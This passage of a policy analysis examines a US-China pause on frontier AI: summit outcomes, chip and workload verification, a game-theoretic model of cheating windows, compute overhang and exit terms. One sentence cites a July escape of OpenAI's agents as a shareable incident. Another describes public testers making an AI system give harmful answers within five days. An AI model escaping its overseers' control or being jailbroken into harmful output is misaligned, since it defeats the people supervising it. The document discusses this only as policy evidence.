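Moving from equal cuts to the last row gives up only 6 of the 80 units and lets China do four times as much research. The United States still has more than twice as much as China. American negotiators would worry that Chinese developers might get more out of each chip, and that China might have hidden some of its research beforehand. The 50% offer leaves more room for both risks.

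In a full pause, China's compensation would have to be chips, access to foreign models, or a promise about what happens when the pause ends.

The draft treaty looks especially hard for China to accept. American companies could keep using their existing models, but no Chinese developer could legally train an equal. The restrictions on chip research would also make it much harder for China's chipmakers to catch up with TSMC. Scher and colleagues still think the treaty would give up America's technological lead, because American companies could no longer build on it. China would also get an equal seat on the council and easier access to foreign chips. It would probably ask to be allowed to develop its chip industry up to TSMC's present level, under inspection.

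### What the two governments agreed in 2026

Trump and Xi met three times in 2026. They discussed AI guardrails in Beijing in May but signed nothing, and by September American companies still had not shipped the chips the US government had licensed for sale to China, according to Stan (2026) in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*.

Xi's state visit to Washington in September achieved a little more. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits, with another exchange by November, and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". China's State Council made the same two commitments but used the term AI instead of SI.

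The difference in wording is smaller than it looks, because Trump prefers to call all artificial intelligence "super intelligence". On 29 September he ordered the US government to do the same, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The dialogue is therefore not specifically about AI far beyond human ability.

The two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). They did not sign a formal agreement on AI, as Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) note in *Before the first AI crisis*. Their statements did not define an incident or set a date for opening the channel. Officials were still developing the channel in mid-November and planned to exchange methods for testing advanced models, EconoTimes reported in *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence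 Incidents* (2026). Those exchanges could make Amodei's second level easier to reach.

In Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for the United States and China to work together on safety and keep AI under human control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the two leaders agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. Trump said they also discussed superintelligence, but he did not define it.

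The next day Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither government has explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). The written statements released after the talks did not mention the agreement, and keeping it would not slow the development of stronger models.

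The leaders announced no limits on training, research or compute, and no inspections. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) lists AI chips and export controls among the main disagreements that remain. The United States had tightened its chip restrictions just before the meeting, which could give it more to trade later, but nobody has publicly offered to relax the controls in return for Chinese restraint on AI. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that analysts see the new restrictions as a threat to the wider truce.

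The incident channel offers a low-stakes way to test whether either government will give something up. Each could use it to send the other a full technical account of one serious failure at home. The United States could begin with the July escape of OpenAI's agents, since much of that story is already public. If China replied with an incident that outsiders didn't know about, that would be better evidence of its willingness to cooperate than any summit statement so far.

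## Monitoring the pause, answering breaches and ending it

A pause needs inspectors, whereas governments can tell each other about AI accidents without letting anyone into a data center. A government that stops frontier development has to find out whether its rival has stopped too, and early enough to respond. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the inspectors' job into checking the computing a country declares and making sure it has declared everything. Under a pause, inspectors also have to find out whether researchers are still looking for better ways to build AI.

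### Finding the chips

Inspectors could start counting chips immediately. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes how inspectors would visit data centers, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips from the factory onwards to searching for secret data centers, because few companies make the chips and a developer can spread one training run over several sites.

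Chips that companies have already sold are harder to find. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but located the buildings for only 15% of the total. Epoch AI looked only for large sites, so a government with access to sales records could do better. Satellite images reliably reveal data centers that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, but smaller ones are hard to tell from ordinary buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to be the first part of the monitoring to fail as better methods reduce the compute needed to break the rules.

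The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026) recommends a US-Chinese deal called Plan A. The project estimates that inspectors could find 98.5% of existing chips, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The missing 1.5% would be about 300,000 chips today, which could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in about ten days if they were as fast as H100s. However, the project calculates that a secret effort of that size would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage, so it is less worried about these chips than the ten-day figure suggests.

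### Checking what the chips are doing

Counting chips doesn't show whether they are serving customers or training a new model. Inspectors can always rule out training by switching the chips off. The AI Futures Project warns that governments that agreed to a pause without preparing for it might have to shut down most of their AI chips for a while. Companies would then lose the customer revenue that makes a pause bearable, so they have a financial reason to help develop better ways to tell the two uses apart.

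One method resembles a tax audit. A data center lists every job it has run, and inspectors repeat a sample of the jobs on computers that both governments trust. The operator then has to show that too few unexplained chip-hours remain for a violation. For example, 100,000 H100s provide 72 million chip-hours in 30 days. If inspectors can account for 98% of them, the remaining 2% are enough for about 2 × 10^24 operations. That is far below a cap of 10^26, but twice the limit above which Scher and colleagues' draft treaty bans training. A stricter limit therefore requires much more precise accounting.

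Inspectors could also attach devices that copy the data passing between chips and compare it with the declared job. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes such a device but gives only a schematic design. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) explores whether the electrical current a chip draws can confirm what the chip is running. This method would reveal less about a company's code than copying its data.

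Scher and Thiergart find it especially promising to limit the connections between groups of chips. A group of 128 chips might have fast connections inside it and only a slow one to the outside. It could still send text to customers, but it could not efficiently join other groups in a large training run. Inspectors would need to see the hardware but not the code.

In 2024 Scher and Thiergart thought most of the methods they reviewed needed years of development. According to Astral Codex Ten, the equipment for Plan A should take one or two years. But Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* points out that Plan A's own assessment lists core parts of this work as not started or not on track. Until the equipment exists and experts have tried to defeat it, a pause would have to rely mainly on physical access and people.

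### Finding out whether research continues

The experiments behind a better training method can be small. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a finding that about half of the innovations used in the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 needed no more than about eight H100 chips. That is around 10^21 operations, which cost about $1,400 at $2 per chip-hour. Scher knows of no method that could find every group of chips that small. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a secret project would eventually need more chips and become easier to find.

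Scher lists 28 ways to check on research, and many of them depend on people disclosing what they know. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. An AI agreement could offer similar rewards, along with asylum for the informant's family. Inspectors could also interview researchers, as chemical weapons inspectors are allowed to interview staff at the sites they visit.

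No one knows how well whistleblowing would work against a state. Baker and colleagues say it depends on how many people take part in a secret project and how loyal they are. As AI systems take over more of the research, a project needs fewer people, so fewer can report it.

Inspectors can do better inside companies they already know about. The US nuclear regulator has kept resident inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978, and embedded evaluators could do the same at AI companies. An AI system could also search a company's code for forbidden research and show foreign inspectors only what it flags, though both governments would have to trust the system.

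The ratings in this table are judgments based on these sources.

| Method | Reliability | Intrusiveness | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip counts and cameras | High at declared sites | Moderate | Usable now |
| Satellite images | High above 10 megawatts, poor below | Low | Usable now |
| Repeating declared jobs | Potentially high | High, since inspectors need code and data | Needs computers both sides trust |
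| Network devices | Potentially high | High | Early designs |
| Power and current sensors | Uncertain | Low to moderate | Research |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Unpredictable | High for staff | Usable now |
| Resident auditors | Good at known companies, none elsewhere | Very high | Usable now |

### How long a cheat needs to catch up

If a follower secretly restarts its research, the leader has to find out and respond before losing its lead. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) calculates how long the leader has to do this and how that time changes during a pause.

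In his model, a follower improves through its own research and by copying the leader. Suppose its own research closes *a* of the gap each month, and copying closes a fraction *δ* of whatever gap remains. If the gap is *G* when the leader stops, the follower catches up after

T = ln(1 + δG/a) / δ months.

For example, let G be 1 and let the follower be six months behind, so that it advances by 1/6 a month. If 80% of that progress comes from copying, δ is about 0.132 and *a* about 0.034, which makes T about 12 months. The follower closes 69% of the gap in the first six months, but then has less left to copy, so it takes another six months to close the remaining 31%.

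Gan's full model also assumes that compute doubles every six months and that the speed of research rises with the square root of compute. Chips keep accumulating during a pause even though neither country's AI improves. A secret project that starts in month 24 has 16 times as much compute as one that starts on the first day, so its own research begins four times as fast. It catches up in 5.74 months instead of 12.

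### When monitoring costs more than the pause is worth

As the window shrinks, inspectors have to catch cheats faster, which costs more. To find out when the cost becomes too high, Gan assigns each country a payoff for four outcomes.

| Outcome for one country | Payoff |
|---|---|
| Both pause (C) | 2.5 |
| It breaks out and its rival doesn't respond (T) | 3.2 |
| Both race (R) | 1.0 |
| It waits while its rival breaks out (S) | 0.6 |

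These payoffs come from invented values. Survival is worth 1 to each country, and control over AI is worth another 4, which the countries split equally if both pause or both develop AI. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one develops AI and 40% if both do. Developing AI lowers a country's payoff by 0.8, and pausing lowers it by 0.2. Each country's payoff from a joint pause is therefore 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5.

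Suppose inspectors detect a secret project at an average rate of *m* times a month. If the response window lasts *w* months, the chance that they find it in time is 1 − e^(−mw). The other country then restarts and both race. Cheating doesn't pay if

e^(−mw) × (T − R) ≤ C − R,

or m ≥ ln(2.2/1.5)/w = 0.383/w. This is the compliance condition.

Monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 27 × *m*, and a country joins only if that is no more than the 1.5 it gains from a joint pause rather than a race. This participation condition limits *m* to at most 1.5/27, or about 0.0556. Both conditions hold only if the window is at least 0.383/0.0556 = 6.89 months.

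| Month of the pause | Response window in months | Detection rate needed | Cost of monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 0.86 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | 1.01 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.20 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.46 |
| 18.9 | 6.89 | 0.0556 | 1.50 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 1.80 |

After month 18.9, monitoring good enough to deter cheating costs more than the pause is worth, even though the leader is still as far ahead as on the first day. Gan also calculates how this date changes when he varies one input at a time.

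| Change | Last month in which a pause can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Follower matches the leader's safety research, and inspectors verify it | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | No agreement |
| Leader needs one month to restart | 14.8 |
| Leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Leader would win 55% of control in a race | 10.8 |
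| Follower has as much compute as the leader and copies nothing | No agreement |

Matched safety research makes a joint pause safer and therefore more valuable. It lets Gan lower the risk from 10% to 6.8%, which cuts the shortest workable window from 6.89 to 5.44 months. With monitoring at half the cost, deterrence still holds at month 31.8. Anyone who started cheating from then on could not catch up before the planned 36-month pause ended.

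### How far to trust the dates

All the dates depend on invented payoffs and costs, so a treaty should not adopt the 18.9-month figure. On the first day, inspectors have only a 32% chance of catching a cheat in time. That is enough to make cheating not worthwhile on average, but a government that cheats anyway has a 68% chance of succeeding. The most monitoring that the two countries would pay for raises the chance of catching a cheat to only 49%. A defense ministry that wanted a 90% chance would need monitoring to cost less than a third of the assumed amount.

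Gan's follower does only about as much research of its own as 1.7% of the leader's compute would support. Parrack estimates that China has about a ninth of American AI compute. If China used its chips equally well, that compute would give it a third of the American research speed. That speed falls between two of Gan's test cases, in which the agreement ends after 8.0 and 2.5 months.

Gan also tests two other levels of danger from racing, and the agreement ends sooner under both. His main example assumes a 40% chance of catastrophe in a race, but the scenario he uses for AI development implies 80%. At that level, a leader that caught its rival cheating would rather keep waiting than join a race, so it can't credibly threaten to restart. The threat becomes credible after 6.1 months of safety research, and the agreement then holds only until month 10.4. If the chance of catastrophe is about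 28%, a pause is worth so little that the agreement lasts only about three days.

The model also assumes that being overtaken is decisive. But in Gan's own simulation, a leader that waits the full 36 months while the follower cheats still reaches the most advanced AI first, because it has much more research capacity. Cheating then helps the follower only if a temporary lead is useful in itself, for example in a military crisis. The conclusion least affected by these problems is that the response window shrinks as long as usable compute keeps growing.

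### Answering a breach

The deadline for detecting a secret project should get shorter as the pause goes on. Inspectors who take ten months to find one are fast enough at the start but too slow a year later, when a cheat needs only 8.61 months to catch up.

How quickly the other country can restart also matters, since each month of delay shortens the agreement by about four months in Gan's example. Both governments would want to keep staff and chips on standby, and each might mistake the other's standby team for a secret project. They should agree in advance what such a team may do and let inspectors watch it.

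Much of the evidence will be ambiguous, such as a missing shipment of chips or unexplained power use. Restarting a race over a clerical error would be reckless, but waiting for proof could use up the time available to respond. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets members demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member country, which has no right to refuse. Scher notes that no member has ever used this right. In an AI pause, a missing shipment could trigger such an inspection within days. If the country refused, the others could stop its chip deliveries, and if they had proof of forbidden training, they could drop their own limits.

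### Pausing while a rival races

The AI Futures Project thinks the United States could pause alone for about a year. It estimates the American lead at four to eight months, but expects China to need about a year to catch up because much of China's progress comes from copying American models and methods. If China came close, the United States could speed up again. The project also hopes that China might follow the example, and that American companies would use the time to protect their models from theft.

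Gan took his 12-month catch-up time from this estimate, so his model can't confirm the estimate. But he calculates what different American rules could achieve in that time if the follower keeps racing, measured by the chance that either country causes a catastrophe.

| Rule for the leader | Chance of catastrophe | Does the leader stay ahead? |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 80% | Yes |
| 12-month pause, research compute goes to safety | 29% | Yes, but with no time left |
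| 5% of compute for research, 25% for safety | 41% | Yes |
| 12-month pause, all compute serves customers | 71% | No |
| Only older models may help with research | 87% | Yes |
| Monthly ceiling on risk | 97% | Yes |

The last two rules are worse than no rule. They lower the risk from the leader's own AI, but they slow the leader mainly in the late stage, when its models are most dangerous. The follower, which does less safety research, can then nearly catch up, leaving two very dangerous projects instead of one. Slowing the late stage can therefore backfire when one country does it alone, although it is attractive when everyone does it.

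The customers-only rule is the easiest to introduce, but it helps little if the US pauses alone because it also stops safety research. A US government that expects to pause alone should reserve compute for safety research from the start.

These results assume that the first country to finish ends the danger from the other. If the follower's AI remains dangerous afterwards, the chance of catastrophe is 99% with no rule and 94% with the pause that devotes research compute to safety. A pause by one country then reduces the risk very little. Unless the follower also improves its safety research, even a joint 24-month pause leaves the risk at 79%, compared with 7% under the original assumption.

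Better security would lengthen the year the United States has before a follower catches up. If the follower could copy only half as fast, it would need 14.9 months to catch up instead of 12. Halving the growth of its research capacity, for example with export controls, would add only 1.3 months. A follower that did not need to copy would catch up in six months.

### Compute that piles up during a pause

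The AI Futures Project compares compute that builds up during a pause to dry tinder, because it could make AI development explosively fast once the pause ends. Better algorithms can accumulate in the same way.

Under Plan A, the two governments would put existing and new chips in sites that both can inspect, and jointly raise a ceiling on how capable AI may become. They would pause in 2035, when AI is at about the level of top human experts, and resume in 2040. Chip production would continue throughout. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* (2026) estimates that compute would grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project assumes that each tenfold increase makes runaway AI self-improvement about five times as fast. Together, these figures imply that a process that would have taken a year would take two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

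Gan's square-root rule gives a milder result, about five weeks in 2033 and four days in 2040, though four days is probably too short for any government to negotiate a new agreement.

Plan A proposes mutually assured compute destruction. The United States would put nearly all its data centers in Mongolia, where China could destroy them, and its chips would need regular encrypted messages from China to keep working. China would put its data centers in Canada on the same terms. If either country secretly raced ahead, the other would destroy its data centers.

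Forethought doubts that a country would destroy a rival's data centers after catching it cheating. If China did this to the United States, it would lose its own data centers in return. Both countries would still have some chips in storage, but China's compute would fall from about half of America's to a tenth, hurting its chances in the race that followed. Yet if China held back, the United States would win by cheating, unlike in nuclear deterrence, which succeeds when nobody fires.

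*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* adds that radar can detect a missile launch, while experts would argue for days over whether an AI project had become dangerous. A country that depended less on AI might also use the mechanism to cripple its rival for unrelated reasons. A member of the Plan A team replied that even an imperfect deal would be much better than the present situation. That may be right, but a government still has to decide whether to give a rival the means to damage its economy.

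Another answer is to limit the number of chips. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) includes production caps among its tools for a pause. Forethought leans towards stopping hardware growth first and letting AI improve slowly through software. Its main reason is that governments can allow more chips later but would find it very hard to destroy existing factories and data centers. The drawbacks are that secret projects can steal software more easily than chips, and that AI systems that improve through hardware alone are probably easier to keep safe.

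A chip limit would also undermine the deal with companies. AI companies would make up for lost research by serving more customers, and Nvidia would avoid heavy losses by selling them chips for that purpose. Letting the number of chips grow therefore makes the pause easier for companies to accept but more dangerous to leave. A designer could allow enough new chips to meet customer demand, require that they be kept in small groups of chips with slow outside connections, and stop further growth if inspectors fall behind.

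Releasing compute to research gradually is the simplest answer, but it works only if the pause ends on schedule. Suppose a company uses 50 of its 100 units of compute for research, then pauses research for two years while its total grows to 1,600. If it went back to using half for research, it would have 800 units and could work four times as fast as before the pause from the first day. An agreement could instead restart research at 50 units and let that amount double every three months. If total compute kept doubling every six months, research would take two years to get back to half of the total.

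| Answer | If the pause ends on schedule | If the deal collapses | Who bears most of the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on chip growth | Smaller jump | Smaller jump | Chipmakers, and AI companies that want to expand |
| Mutual destruction of compute | No effect | Works only if someone carries it out | Everyone who relies on AI |
| Gradual release | Spreads the jump over years | No effect | Companies with the most idle research capacity |

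### Who decides when to end a pause

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examined treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, the climate and the ozone layer. None specifies a test of success that would end the treaty, and their exit rules mainly cover members that want to leave early. A pause needs such a test because its members intend to resume development at some point. Finke rates candidate tests on four qualities and considers accuracy, meaning how well a test tracks the actual danger, the most important.

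| Condition for relaxing the limits | Accuracy | Ease of checking | Freedom left to governments | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed date | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A single global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |

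A fixed end date for the pause is easy to agree on, but companies can spend the last months preparing to race. If the end depends on the number of incidents instead, someone who wants the pause to continue could cause one. A year without incidents from today's models is also weak evidence that stronger models would be safe.

Progress in safety is in principle the best test for when to end a pause, but it is also the hardest to define. Finke describes a trial in which testers spent about 3,000 hours trying to make an AI system produce harmful answers, and none succeeded on all ten test questions. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. If the first result had been the test for ending a pause, the pause would have ended too early.

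Finke therefore suggests settling the test later. The agreement would run for five years, and a new organization would use that time to propose conditions covering uncontrolled AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. The governments would have to approve the conditions. If they couldn't agree, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it.

The organization would provide expertise, and the governments would keep the final decision. This makes the arrangement easier to join, but a government that benefits from what happens without a deal can block a compromise. If the agreement lapses by default, a government eager to race can end the pause by refusing a deal. If it continues by default, the most cautious government can prolong the pause in the same way. Short automatic extensions, each with slightly looser limits, would give both governments a reason to negotiate.

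Five years is also far longer than the 18.9 months in Gan's example. The two proposals are compatible only if monitoring becomes much cheaper, compute grows more slowly or the limits loosen in steps. Astral Codex Ten gives more reasons a pause can't last indefinitely: arms control deals tend to collapse, hidden projects continue, and better technology may eventually let someone train dangerous AI on a university's computers.

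Exit terms also affect who joins. A government's view of AI may change quickly, so Finke expects governments to prefer an agreement they can leave. A government that sees no legal way out may cheat instead. But easy exits also make the other members' promises less valuable. The United States withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 under a clause about "extraordinary events", and Russia could not hold it to the treaty.

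Finke would allow withdrawal in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. He has in mind a country outside the agreement suddenly acquiring enough chips to catch up. The fastest construction of a frontier data center so far also took about four months. He would omit the withdrawal clause if every country able to build frontier AI had joined.

The leader and the follower will probably want different exit terms. The leader mainly fears that a rival will catch up in secret, so it will want to be able to leave quickly. The follower will want a guarantee that the leader can't use its larger stock of chips to pull further ahead as soon as the pause ends. Ending the pause gradually would provide that. The leader can accept a slower exit if inspections are good enough and if the limits and inspections stay in force throughout the notice period. If they lapsed when a country gave four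 months' notice, that country would get a four-month head start.
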